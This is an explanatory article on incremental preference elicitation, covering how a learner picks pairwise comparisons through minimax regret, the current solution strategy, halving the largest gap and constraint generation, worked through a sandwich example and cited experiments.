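# Choosing which comparisons to ask a person when computation is limited: incremental and possibilistic preference elicitation

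## Learning a person's preferences from comparisons

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to find out what they want, so that an adviser or a computer program can recommend an option, such as a flat, a job or a medical test. Each option, or *alternative*, has scores on several *criteria*, which usually conflict. Loïc Adam's PhD thesis, *Learning Preferences under Severe Uncertainty* (2024), gives the example of cars, where a lower price often means a less efficient car.

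The most common question is a pairwise comparison, "do you prefer A or B?". *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) attributes its popularity to how little mental effort it takes to answer. In *incremental elicitation*, the learner (the program that asks the questions) asks one question at a time and chooses each based on the earlier answers. Choosing good questions is the hard part, because people tire of answering and the learner has to compute its next question while the person waits.

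### Why not ask for the weights

Asking people directly how much each criterion matters would be quicker, but it is unclear what their answers mean. A weight compares a move from worst to best on one criterion with the same move on another, so it should shrink when the gap between worst and best shrinks. If all the sandwiches in a shop cost within a few cents of each other, price should get almost no weight, even from someone careful with money. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) reports two experiments in which directly stated importance weights did not change with the range. Weights from two more elaborate methods were more sensitive to the range, but still less than theory requires.

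The numbers also depend on the procedure. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) asked 407 people, mostly students, to evaluate three jobs of their own choosing using five methods. All five methods gave the same order of the three jobs for 56% of the participants, and put the same job first for 69%. For the remaining 31%, the recommended job depended on which method was used.

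People may also not know their own weights. In the first of four studies in *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), 191 adults made 14 choices among imaginary high schools with seven attributes each, then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The stated weights correlated at 0.52 on average with the weights that best explained the choices. Simulated people with perfect self-knowledge reached 0.79, so measurement noise explains some of the shortfall, but far from all of it. Across the four studies, the average correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the stated weights predicted a different choice in 16 to 21% of decisions.

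*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much more accurate self-reports. Participants made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes and then reported their weights. The mean correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of rental homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people in the home studies looked at a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. So the strong claim that people have no insight into their own weights looks wrong. However, a learner would have to ask people for their weights before they made the choices, and it remains open how accurate their reports would be then.

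Stated weights therefore probably carry information, but they are an unreliable basis for a recommendation. Comparing options also takes less effort than stating parameters, according to *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013), which is why decision analysts use comparisons so widely.

### Preference models and the sandwich example

An answer about A and B says nothing about C unless something connects them. The connection is a *preference model*, a formula with unknown parameters that turns an alternative's scores into one value. The simplest is the weighted sum. With scores x₁ to x_q on q criteria, the value is

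f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_q x_q,

where the weights w₁ to w_q are at least zero and add up to 1.

*Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (Adam and Destercke, 2021) uses an example small enough to work by hand. A person wants the best of four sandwiches, each scored from 0 to 10 on flavour and on price, where a price score of 10 means very cheap. The weights on flavour and price add up to 1, so a single number w, the weight on flavour, fully describes the person's preferences.

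| Sandwich | Flavour | Cheapness | Value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5 | 9 | 9 − 4w | w is below 0.5 |
| Duck | 10 | 0 | 10w | w is above 0.7 |
| Fish | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4w | never |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 7 | w is between 0.5 and 0.7 |

Someone with w = 0.9 values the duck at 9 and the fish at 7.6. No other sandwich beats the fish on both criteria, yet for every w either the ham or the duck has a higher value. In *Possibilistic preference elicitation by Minimax regret*, the slides of a later talk, Adam and Destercke (2022) use pizzas instead of sandwiches and add a pineapple pizza with scores of 2 and 4. Ham beats pineapple on both criteria, so a learner can drop the pineapple before asking any questions.

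Two richer models are common. The ordered weighted average sorts an alternative's scores from worst to best and attaches the weights to the positions, so a large first weight penalises any bad score. With 0.7 on the worse score and 0.3 on the better, the fish comes to 5.2 and the duck to 3. The Choquet integral puts weights on groups of criteria as well as on single ones. This lets criteria interact, so being both tasty and cheap can count for more, or less, than the two merits taken separately. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) describes it as the most studied model of such interactions. It needs more parameters, however. Even a version that allows only pairs of criteria to interact has n + n(n−1)/2 parameters for n criteria, or 55 for ten.

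Morris and colleagues found that a full weighted sum best described only 40% of their participants, while the rest took shortcuts. Some shortcuts are still weighted sums (looking only at flavour means w = 1), so weighted sums fit more people than that figure suggests. Work on problems with very large sets of combinations also relies on weighted sums for convenience, because the search software often cannot handle non-linear formulas.

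### What one answer does to the weights

Suppose the person prefers ham to duck. Under the weighted sum this means 7 ≥ 10w, so w is at most 0.7. The answer cuts the line from 0 to 1 at 0.7 and removes everything to the right. The remaining weights, which agree with every answer so far, form the *feasible set*.

With three criteria, the possible weights fill a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a straight line. With four, they fill a pyramid with triangular faces, and each answer cuts it along a plane. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) gives the general form. Each answer cuts along a hyperplane, the counterpart of a line or plane in any number of dimensions, and the feasible set is a polyhedron, a flat-sided body that gets smaller with each cut.

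The cuts are straight because the weights enter the formula linearly. Preferring x to y means w·(x − y) ≥ 0, where the dot means multiplying each criterion's weight by the difference on that criterion and adding the results. Only the difference between the two alternatives matters, so *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) treats that difference as the question. Two pairs whose differences point in the same direction are the same question, and asking the second adds no information. The ordered weighted average and the Choquet integral are also linear in their parameters, so the cuts are straight for them too.

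Straight cuts also make the computation manageable. The learner must repeatedly find best and worst cases over the feasible set, such as the largest margin by which fish could still beat ham. The set contains infinitely many weights, but because its sides are flat, a linear quantity always reaches its maximum and minimum at corners. *Linear programming* is the standard technique for finding the right corner without listing them all, which matters because the number of corners can grow very fast with the number of criteria.

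In the sandwich example, the corners are the two ends of an interval. Fish's score minus ham's is 4w − 3, which runs from −3 at w = 0 to −0.2 at w = 0.7, so it is always negative. The person's answer that they prefer ham to duck therefore implies that they also prefer ham to fish, and the learner doesn't need to ask about that pair. This holds only if the answer was correct, since a mistaken answer permanently rules out the person's true weights.

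### Finding the best alternative without learning the weights

Suppose the person then compares ham with cheese and prefers ham again. That gives 7 ≥ 9 − 4w, so w is at least 0.5. Ham is the best sandwich for every weight from 0.5 to 0.7, so the learner can stop after two of the six possible questions without finding the exact value of w. If the person had preferred duck in the first question, one answer would have been enough, because duck is the best sandwich for every weight from 0.7 to 1.

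Starting with duck against fish is worse, because either answer leaves two possible winners. The cut for this comparison is at w = 2/3. If the person picks duck, duck and ham remain possible winners; if they pick fish, cheese and ham do.

Learning the weights themselves is a different task and usually takes longer. None of the six sandwich pairs has its cut above 0.75, so questions about these four sandwiches cannot distinguish a person with w = 0.8 from one with w = 0.95. To separate them, the learner would have to ask about made-up sandwiches. That can be worthwhile when the weights will be used for many later decisions, but not when the person only wants to choose lunch.

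The saving grows with the number of alternatives, because n alternatives make n(n−1)/2 pairs. Four sandwiches make six pairs, 15 alternatives make 105, and 100 make 4,950. A knockout tournament would find the best of 15 alternatives in 14 questions if every answer were correct, but one wrong answer could eliminate the best alternative, and the tournament would make no use of the criteria.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, used simulations to measure how much it helps to ask every possible comparison. Unlike the model above, theirs estimates a priority for each alternative directly, from answers giving how many times better one alternative is than another, with random error. With 15 alternatives and three rising levels of error, their method found the truly best one in 85.9%, 75.2% and 65.2% of runs after 45 comparisons.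 Asking all 105 comparisons raised or lowered these figures only slightly, to 85.5%, 76.1% and 67.5%. The difference was clearly more than chance only at the highest level of error.

In the same simulations, with 30 comparisons and the middle level of error, a design meant to estimate all 15 priorities accurately found the best alternative 60.6% of the time, about as often as picking pairs at random (61.4%). The paper's own rule, which mostly compares the current leader with its strongest untested rivals, found it 68.2% of the time. The respondents were simulated, so the exact figures may not hold for real people, but the reason for the difference is general. Comparisons among clearly inferior alternatives improve the estimates but do little to identify the best alternative.

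### The elicitation loop

Nearly all incremental methods share one loop:

1. Represent what the answers so far imply about the weights. At the start this is usually every allowed weight.
2. Choose a pair of alternatives.
3. Ask the person which of the two is better.
4. Update the representation, for instance by cutting the feasible set.
5. Stop and recommend an alternative if the result is good enough; otherwise go back to step 2.

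Methods differ mainly in the first two steps. Some keep a feasible set, some grade each candidate set of weights by plausibility, and others put a probability distribution over the weights. Some choose the question that bears on the largest loss the recommendation could still cause, some choose the one with the greatest expected benefit, and others try to cut the feasible set in half.

Decision analysts had working methods for learning preferences from comparisons by the 1980s. Sage and White (1984), in *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support*, built ARIADNE, a system that let people rank a few alternatives and used linear programming to find which weights fitted the ranking. A handful of rankings gave useful bounds, but Sage and White warned that many rankings would make the computation cumbersome. Korhonen, Wallenius and Zionts (1984), in *Solving the Discrete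 Multiple Criteria Problem using Convex Cones*, started from arbitrary weights, asked the person to compare the alternative that scored best under those weights with several others, and used the answers to eliminate alternatives and find new weights.

AI researchers took up the problem around 2000. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied prenatal testing, where a patient's decision could lead to more than 70 outcomes. They judged it "virtually impossible" to elicit anyone's exact values for all of them. Their program started with a probability distribution over the values a patient might hold, then asked the question with the highest expected improvement to the decision. It could learn the starting distribution from earlier patients. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*,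 Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) considered worst cases instead of probabilities. Their method also handled sets of alternatives too large to list, such as all the permitted configurations of a product.

### Four costs

Every method in this field makes trade-offs among the number of questions, the effort each question takes, the computing time and the accuracy of the result. Accuracy can mean how close the recommended alternative is to the best one or how close the estimated weights are to the true weights, and a method may do well on one measure and badly on the other.

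Counting questions alone can be misleading, because some take much more effort to answer than others. Asking how many times better one job is than another tells the learner more than asking which is better, but the question is harder to answer. Chajewska and colleagues used even harder questions. A typical medical example asks whether the person would take a drug that cures a condition with some probability and otherwise causes a painless death. People need training to answer such questions, and many still give inconsistent answers.

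Computing time matters because the person is waiting. It is negligible for a short list of alternatives. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek needed about 0.05 milliseconds per question with 7 to 15 alternatives. When there are too many alternatives to list, finding the worst case is a hard optimisation problem. Boutilier and colleagues found that stopping this computation early kept the program responsive and added hardly any questions. They also pointed out that going from a nearly optimal choice to the optimal one may take more effort from the person than the improvement justifies.

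## Choosing the next comparison by worst-case regret

At each step, the learner needs an alternative to recommend if the person stops answering and a pair to ask about if they continue. Minimax regret provides both. The learner computes the most the person could lose by accepting each alternative, given that their weights could lie anywhere in the feasible set. It recommends the alternative with the smallest worst-case loss, then asks the person to compare it with the rival that could cause that loss.

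### From one pair to minimax regret

Write W for the feasible set and f_w(x) for the value of alternative x under weights w. If the learner recommends x when the person could have had y, the regret is f_w(y) − f_w(x). The learner doesn't know w, so it takes the worst case over W. This is the *pairwise maximum regret*:

PMR(x, y; W) = max over w in W of [f_w(y) − f_w(x)].

The *maximum regret* of x is its pairwise maximum regret against its worst rival:

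MR(x; W) = max over y of PMR(x, y; W).

*Minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret that any recommendation can achieve:

MMR(W) = min over x of MR(x; W).

Boutilier and colleagues describe this as a game in which the learner picks a recommendation, and then an imaginary adversary picks the weights in W that make it look as bad as possible.

The table below, from Adam and Destercke, gives the pairwise maximum regrets in the sandwich example before the person has answered any questions. It has a row for each sandwich the learner might recommend and a column for each sandwich the person might have preferred.

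| Recommended | Cheese | Duck | Fish | Ham | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Duck | 9 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Fish | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Ham | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

For instance, duck beats ham by 10w − 7, which reaches its maximum of 3 at w = 1. Ham has the lowest maximum regret, so the learner would recommend ham if it had to stop now.

### The current solution strategy

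Boutilier and colleagues proposed the *current solution strategy* for choosing questions. The learner asks the person to compare the current recommendation with the alternative that could beat it by the largest margin. If the person prefers the recommendation, the answer rules out the weights that produced this worst case. If the person prefers the alternative, those weights remain feasible and minimax regret may not fall, though the answer usually still rules out a large part of the set of feasible weights.

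Ham's regret is largest against duck, so the learner first asks the person to choose between ham and duck. If the person chooses duck, w is at least 0.7. Duck is the best sandwich for all those values of w, so its maximum regret is 0 and the learner can stop.

If the person says ham, w is at most 0.7, and the recommendation changes to cheese, even though the person has just chosen ham. This is because ham could still be worth 2 less than cheese (at w = 0), whereas cheese can be worth at most 0.8 less than any other sandwich (at w = 0.7). Minimax regret falls from 3 to 0.8.

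The next question depends on how the learner breaks a tie. At w = 0.7, ham and duck are both worth 7, so they tie as the worst-case opponent for cheese. Comparing cheese with ham, whose cut is at w = 0.5, determines which option is best. Comparing cheese with duck puts the cut at about 0.64, and if the person prefers cheese, ham could still be better, so the learner has to ask a third question. A sensible learner would drop duck before choosing the opponent, because duck can no longer be strictly best for any remaining weight.

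### Regret compared with worst-case value

A more obvious cautious rule, *maximin*, recommends the alternative whose lowest possible value is highest. The two rules disagree once the person has preferred ham to duck. Ham is worth 7 whatever the weights, and cheese is worth between 6.2 and 9, so maximin picks ham. Choosing ham over cheese avoids a loss of at most 0.8 points but can forgo a gain of as much as 2.

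Maximin is more conservative because it judges each alternative by the weights that are worst for it, which may differ between alternatives, while regret compares alternatives under the same weights. Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that a choice incurs regret under some weights only if another choice would have done better under them. If every sandwich is poor value for a certain w, that w can determine a maximin decision even though no choice would have helped.

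Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that many regard minimax regret as too cautious, and that it violates the principle of irrelevant alternatives, because adding an option that isn't chosen can change which of the others is chosen. In the sandwich example, suppose the learner knows only that w is at least 0.1 and the shop sells only cheese and fish. Cheese has a maximum regret of 3 and fish 4.2, so the learner recommends cheese. If the shop adds duck, which has a maximum regret of 7.6, cheese's maximum regret rises to 5 while fish's stays at 4.2, so the learner recommends fish instead.

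This is a defect in a rule for making a final decision with no further information. It matters less in elicitation, where the recommendation is provisional and further answers can reduce regret to zero. At zero, the recommendation is best for every remaining weight, so adding options that never beat it can't change the result. Boutilier and colleagues respond similarly to the charge of excessive caution, arguing that a few well-chosen questions often reduce worst-case regret to very low levels.

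### Why minimax regret never rises

Adam and Destercke give a short proof that minimax regret can't increase as answers accumulate. Let W be the feasible set before an answer and W′ the feasible set after it. The answer only removes weights, so W′ is contained in W.

1. The largest value of a quantity over W′ cannot exceed its largest value over W. So PMR(x, y; W′) ≤ PMR(x, y; W) for every pair.
2. MR(x; W′) is the largest of these pairwise figures for x. None of them has risen, so MR(x; W′) ≤ MR(x; W).
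3. Let x\* be the recommendation before the answer. Then MMR(W′) ≤ MR(x\*; W′) ≤ MR(x\*; W) = MMR(W).

This holds even for a useless question, so it doesn't show that regret ever reaches zero. Regret can reach zero only if the questions are informative. Boutilier and colleagues argue that under the current solution strategy, both answers are always possible while minimax regret is above zero. Some remaining weights must favour the opponent, or there would be no regret. Some must also favour the recommendation, or at least make the two equal, because if the opponent were better for every remaining weight, it would have lower maximum regret and the learner would have recommended it instead.

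Apart from exact ties, the learner therefore never asks about the same pair twice. A finite list of alternatives has finitely many pairs, so minimax regret eventually reaches zero.

An answer can lower the limit on the person's loss while raising the loss itself. Suppose a person has w = 0.6, so ham is the best sandwich for them. Before any question, the learner recommends ham, and the person loses nothing. They then truthfully say that they prefer ham to duck, and the learner switches to cheese, which is worth 6.6 to them instead of 7. The limit has fallen from 3 to 0.8, but the actual loss has risen from 0 to 0.4. Asking one more question, whether they prefer cheese or ham, corrects this.

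### What the guarantee means

In *RIGA* (2023), which applies regret-based elicitation within a search algorithm, the learner stops when minimax regret falls below a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.5, the recommendation's value is within 0.5 of the best alternative's under any remaining weights. If minimax regret is zero, the recommendation is *necessarily optimal*, meaning that no alternative beats it under any of those weights.

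The limit applies to each individual person. Methods based on probabilities usually promise a small average loss, but Boutilier and colleagues argue that this is little comfort to someone whose own recommendation is far from the best. They report that procurement clients raised this objection because they did not want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds were low. A limit on the worst-case loss also limits the average loss, whatever probabilities one assigns to the weights in the feasible set.

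A tolerance is meaningful only if the units of value are meaningful. On the sandwich scale, 0.5 is half a point out of 10, and the person may have no clear sense of how much that is. A tolerance is much easier to interpret when value is measured in money.

The guarantee depends on every answer being correct and on the person's preferences following the chosen family of models. A wrong model family can be as harmful as a wrong answer, even when the person answers honestly. Suppose someone wants the cheapest sandwich with a flavour score of at least 8, which is the fish. Asked to compare ham and duck, they choose duck because ham isn't tasty enough. The learner concludes that w is at least 0.7, recommends duck and reports zero regret. It could never have recommended fish, because no weighted sum makes fish the best sandwich.

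Nothing in this example warns the learner of the error. In *Uncertainty in preference modelling*, Destercke (2026) credits the approach with strong guarantees and quick convergence, but lists its inability to detect mistakes as its main drawback. The current solution strategy cannot detect them because it only asks questions for which either answer is consistent with all the earlier ones, so the person never gets a chance to contradict themselves. The reported regret therefore holds only if the method's assumptions do, and it will look just as reassuring when they are false.

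### How many questions it took in experiments

Boutilier and colleagues tested the current solution strategy on two realistic problems, renting a car and buying a house. They used *bound questions*, which ask whether one parameter of the preference model is above a certain number. (The learner can phrase such a question as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble.) In this version, the learner takes the parameters that determine the value of the recommendation and of its worst opponent, picks the one with the widest remaining range, and asks whether its true value is above the middle of that range.

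| | Car rental | House purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 26 | 20 |
| Possible combinations | 62 billion | 48 million |
| Minimax regret at the start | 18% | 40% |
| Minimax regret later | under 2% after 80 questions | under 5% after about 120 questions |
| Computing time per question | 83 seconds | 14 seconds |

The regret figures are percentages of the best achievable value, averaged over 45 simulated users. Regret in the car problem was almost zero after 160 questions. The computing times are for exact calculations on 2006 hardware. Stopping the calculations early cut the times to five seconds.

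Few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car. Boutilier and colleagues chose very large problems, and they consider 160 questions reasonable only for high-stakes decisions. The simulated users answered every question correctly, so the experiments show how the method performs when its assumptions hold.

These experiments did not test comparisons between two complete alternatives. Boutilier and colleagues expected the strategy to work well with such comparisons but left testing them to later work. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, added comparison questions to the method. Some of these were *local* questions, in which the two options differ on only a few attributes, because people struggle to compare options on more than five or six attributes at once. The simulations by Calvo Pascual and Mazurek give some indirect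 support for the comparison version, since their best rule also compared the current leader with strong rivals. However, they used a different model and a different rule, so the evidence for the strategy is stronger for bound questions than for the comparisons that most later work uses.

### Halving the largest gap

An alternative strategy, *halve largest gap*, reduces uncertainty wherever it is greatest. The learner picks the parameter with the widest remaining range, whether or not it matters to the decision, and asks whether its true value is above the midpoint.

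Unlike the current solution strategy, this rule guarantees a limit on the number of questions needed. Let n be the number of parameters and m an upper limit on the initial regret, found by adding up the widest ranges in each part of the model. Every n questions at least halve this limit, so n·log₂(m/ε) questions are enough to reduce minimax regret to ε. With 50 parameters, about 166 questions are enough to reduce it to a tenth of m.

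In practice, the current solution strategy does much better than halving the largest gap. Regan and Boutilier compared the two on 20 random planning problems, each with ten states and five actions in each state. The person's preferences were 50 unknown *rewards*, one for every combination of state and action. With the current solution strategy, the learner found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the total width of the ranges was still 67.8% of its starting value. Halving the largest gap reduced the total width to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly.

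So the strategy that revealed much less about the person's preferences led to better recommendations. It used no questions on most of the 50 rewards and up to eight on a few that mattered. Another problem, allocating computing resources between servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations.

The same experiments compared regret with maximin. In the server problem, a learner that used maximin both to recommend plans and to choose questions asked about 68% of the combinations. In the random problems, after the first few questions, regret-based elicitation produced plans with a higher worst-case value than maximin did, even though maximin maximises worst-case value. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to the regret-based questions, which removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

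They also measured the actual loss, which a real learner can't observe. It was close to zero after fewer than 50 questions, so about half of the questions served only to prove that the plan already found was good. Someone willing to give up the proof could stop much earlier, but they couldn't determine when to stop from minimax regret alone.

### Counting possible winners, and optimism

*Heuristics for selecting pair-wise elicitation questions in multiple criteria choice problems* (Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen, 2017) presents rules meant to find a single winner in as few comparisons as possible. Some select the question that most reduces the number of alternatives that could still be best. Others use the share of the feasible set in which each alternative comes first, and select the question that makes these shares most uneven, as measured by entropy.

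In the sandwich example, cheese comes first for 50% of the weights, duck for 30% and ham for 20%. If every weight is equally likely, the entropy rule starts with cheese against ham, because half the time the answer is cheese, which ends the search. The current solution strategy starts with ham against duck, because a wrong recommendation there could cause the largest loss. The entropy rule ignores the size of the loss, so it may use questions to separate two alternatives that are almost equally good.

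Ciomek and colleagues found that their rules helped most in problems with many alternatives and few criteria, and with simple value functions. They identified two rules that did well on average or in the least favourable case. They were looking for a unique winner, so the results don't show which rule is best for someone who would accept a nearly optimal recommendation sooner.

Boutilier and colleagues also tried a variant of their current solution strategy that takes less computation. The learner finds the option with the highest possible value (the optimistic choice) and the option with the highest guaranteed value (the pessimistic choice), and asks about the most uncertain parameter in either. In the sandwich example, these options are duck and ham, the same two that the current solution strategy picks. This *optimistic-pessimistic* strategy needed only 0.1 seconds per question and reduced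 regret almost as fast. The learner still has to compute minimax regret from time to time to know when to stop.

A more radical change is to replace minimax regret, which is pessimistic, with an optimistic counterpart. Adam and Destercke (2021) did this in *Incremental elicitation of preferences*, both for making recommendations and for choosing questions. The optimistic version converges in the same way but doesn't offer the same kind of guarantee. In their experiments, which attitude worked better depended heavily on the setting, so pessimism is not always the fastest way to a good recommendation. The best reason to choose it is that it limits the loss.

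### The cost of looking only one question ahead

The main weakness of the current solution strategy is that it is *myopic*. It chooses each question based on the present worst case, without planning later questions or even calculating how each possible answer to the next one would change regret. The sandwich example is small enough that we can do that calculation for all six opening questions.

| First question | Minimax regret after each answer | Worse answer | Average |
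|---|---|---|---|
| Ham or duck | ham 0.8, duck 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Cheese or duck | cheese 0.57, duck 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Fish or duck | fish 0.67, duck 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Cheese or fish | cheese 0.5, fish 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Fish or ham | fish 0, ham 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Cheese or ham | cheese 0, ham 2 | 2 | 1 |

The best opening question depends on the aim. Comparing ham with duck, as the current solution strategy does, gives the lowest regret averaged over the two answers. Comparing cheese with duck gives the lowest regret if the person gives the less favourable answer. Benabbou (2015), in *Possible Optimality and Preference Elicitation for Decision Making*, reports good results from a similar worst-case rule, which picks the question that is most informative under its least helpful answer. In this example, however, opening with cheese against duck always leaves a second question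 to ask.

Starting with cheese against ham gives the worst guarantee after one answer, but finding a proven winner then takes the fewest questions on average. If every weight is equally likely, the average is 1.5 questions, compared with 1.7 when starting with ham against duck and breaking the tie well. So even with four sandwiches, the current solution strategy does not minimize the average number of questions, although the difference is small and the strategy gives a much better guarantee if the person stops after one question.

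The gap can be larger on a long menu of sandwiches, where the sandwich at position t, between 0 and 1, scores 10(2t − t²) on flavour and 10(1 − t²) on cheapness. A person with weight w on flavour likes the sandwich at t = w best, and any other sandwich scores 10(w − t)² lower for them. With no answers, the learner recommends the middle sandwich, and the sandwich that could beat it by the most is at one end of the menu. Comparing these two cuts the range of possible weights a quarter of the way from that end, so three quarters of the range remain if the person prefers the middle sandwich. Comparing the two ends of the menu would have cut the range in half.

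Halving the range takes three questions to bring minimax regret below 0.1 on this menu, while the current solution strategy can take six. If every weight is equally likely, the current solution strategy needs about 23% more questions than halving over a long series. But halving suits this menu unusually well, because there is only one unknown weight and every part of its range matters to the choice. In the problems of Regan and Boutilier, most of the uncertainty did not affect the decision, and a learner that kept halving it wasted most of its questions.

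Boutilier and colleagues compared the current solution strategy with a *myopically optimal* one on 45 small random problems with ten attributes each. For every parameter, the latter computes what minimax regret would be after each answer to a midpoint question, then chooses the question with the largest average reduction in regret. The current solution strategy reduced regret at very nearly the same rate with far less computation.

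This is a good reply to the objection that the strategy doesn't compare possible next questions. It only partly answers the objection that the strategy looks just one step ahead, because the myopically optimal strategy does too. Planning several questions in advance required too much computation to test on anything but tiny problems, so no one has measured how many more questions the strategy asks than the shortest possible series would need.

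For short lists, a learner can check every possible comparison instead of using the current solution strategy. With 15 alternatives, checking both answers to all 105 comparisons takes 210 minimax regret calculations, which are quick at that size. With 100 alternatives, it takes 9,900 calculations to choose each question, each over a longer list, while the current solution strategy needs only one.

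## Computing questions when there are very many options or parameters

With four sandwiches, we can work out every regret by hand. The calculation becomes much harder when the problem grows in any of three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

Computing minimax regret takes one linear program per ordered pair of alternatives, so k alternatives need k(k−1) programs, or 999,000 when k is 1,000. The learner can skip many of these by dropping an alternative as soon as its regret against one rival exceeds the lowest maximum regret found so far. But the number still grows with the square of k in the worst case, as Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani (2017) point out in *Incremental Elicitation of Choquet Capacities for Multicriteria Choice, Ranking and Sorting Problems*.

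The second is alternatives that no one has listed, such as delivery routes or product configurations, which are defined only as combinations that satisfy some constraints. The car rental problem described earlier has 62 billion combinations, and so about 4 × 10²¹ ordered pairs.

The third is the number of parameters. A weighted sum has one weight per criterion, but a full Choquet integral has one for every subset of the criteria. That makes 2ⁿ weights for n criteria, or 1,024 for ten.

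### Constraint generation

When the learner computes minimax regret, each rival adds one constraint, because the recommendation's regret against that rival must stay within the limit. A problem with billions of configurations therefore has billions of constraints. Only a few strong rivals usually matter, and *constraint generation* finds them without going through the rest. The procedure that Boutilier and colleagues use has four steps:

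1. Start a list of rivals with any one permitted alternative.
2. Find the recommendation with the smallest maximum regret against the rivals on the list, ignoring all others. Call this regret m.
3. Search all permitted alternatives for the rival that causes this recommendation the most regret. Call that regret r.
4. If r is larger than m, add the new rival to the list and return to step 2. If they are equal, stop.

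In the sandwich example, suppose the list of rivals starts with cheese. The best recommendation against cheese alone is cheese itself, with m = 0. Step 3 finds that duck could beat cheese by 5, so duck joins the list. Against cheese and duck, the best recommendation is ham, with m = 3. No sandwich can beat ham by more than 3, so r = 3 and the procedure stops without having added fish or ham to the list.

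True minimax regret is always at least m, because m ignores some rivals, and at most r, because the learner can achieve r by making the current recommendation. After the first round m was 0 and r was 5, and after the second both were 3.

Steps 2 and 3 don't require listing the alternatives either. Each is an *integer program*, an optimisation problem in which yes-or-no variables describe a product's features and constraints express the rules for valid products. Standard software, called a solver, can often find the best combination quickly, though some integer programs take a very long time.

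For the car problem, Boutilier and colleagues needed 15 seconds and 63 of the 62 billion constraints to compute minimax regret once. The house problem, with 48 million combinations, took half a second and seven constraints. In random problems with 30 attributes, 47 constraints out of 2.8 × 10¹⁶ were enough on average. Constraint generation therefore makes much larger problems feasible, but computing time still grew exponentially with the number of attributes.

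The calculation gets easier as the person answers more questions. Each answer changes the problem only a little, so the learner can start with the rivals it found last time and usually adds only a few. The answers also tighten the limits on the parameters, which makes some alternatives clearly better and sharply cuts the computing time.

In one run on the car problem, the learner had 30 rivals after 8.9 seconds and needed 57 rivals and 24.6 seconds to finish. If it stops early, as in the experiments described earlier, the person's loss is still guaranteed to be at most r, provided the learner carries out step 3 for the alternative it recommends. However, another recommendation might have had a smaller limit on the loss.

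These times are for bound questions, which give each parameter its own upper and lower limit. A comparison between two complete alternatives links many parameters, so step 3 must choose the rival and the parameters at the same time. That requires multiplying an unknown parameter by a yes-or-no variable, which a linear program can't do directly. Boutilier and colleagues replace each product with a new variable that equals the parameter if the rival has the feature and zero if not. They describe this method in full but did not time it.

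### Splitting the model into small parts

Integer programs also need a compact formula for the value of an alternative. If the values of different houses were unrelated, the model for the house problem would need 48 million numbers. A weighted sum needs very few, but it cannot represent that a pool is worth more when the yard is large and fenced.

A *generalised additive utility* lies between these extremes. It adds up small tables, each covering a few attributes that interact, and an attribute can appear in more than one table. For a house, it might be

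value = f₁(yard, fence, pool) + f₂(yard, nearby park) + f₃(garage) + …

The second table allows a large yard to matter less when a park is nearby. The house model of Boutilier and colleagues has 29 tables, each covering one to three attributes, with 160 entries in total.

Regret splits in the same way when every entry has its own upper and lower limit. For each table, the learner subtracts the lowest possible value of the recommended house's entry from the highest possible value of the rival's entry. If the two houses agree on all the attributes in a table, that table contributes zero, because both houses share the same entry, whatever its value. The sum over all tables is the pairwise maximum regret. The integer program that finds the worst rival therefore grows with the number of table entries, not with the number of houses.

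The calculation is exact if the tables are right. For them to be right, the person must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same chances to every combination of attributes within each table, even if the gambles combine the tables differently. Someone who cares about an interaction that no table covers will violate this condition, and the learner could then report zero regret for the wrong house. A single table containing all the attributes would avoid this problem but remove the benefit of using smaller tables. Boutilier and colleagues assumed that the learner already had the right tables and left learning them to future work.

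### Restricting the questions for Choquet integrals

The parameters of a Choquet integral are weights v(A), one for each group A of criteria. The empty group has weight 0, the group of all criteria has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers its weight. With ten criteria, the last rule alone gives 5,120 constraints.

An alternative's value is computed by sorting its scores from lowest to highest, starting from zero, and adding up the increases. Each increase is multiplied by the weight of the group of criteria that reach the higher score. The fish sandwich scores 8 on flavour and 4 on cheapness. Both criteria reach 4, so the first 4 points count in full. Only flavour reaches 8, so the next 4 points are multiplied by v(flavour), and the value is 4 + 4·v(flavour).

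An alternative with ten criteria has at most ten such levels, so its value depends on at most ten weights. Both alternatives in a pair use the weight for the group of all criteria, so together they involve at most 19 of the 1,024 weights. But earlier answers may tie those 19 weights to others, in which case the learner has to include all the weights in every calculation.

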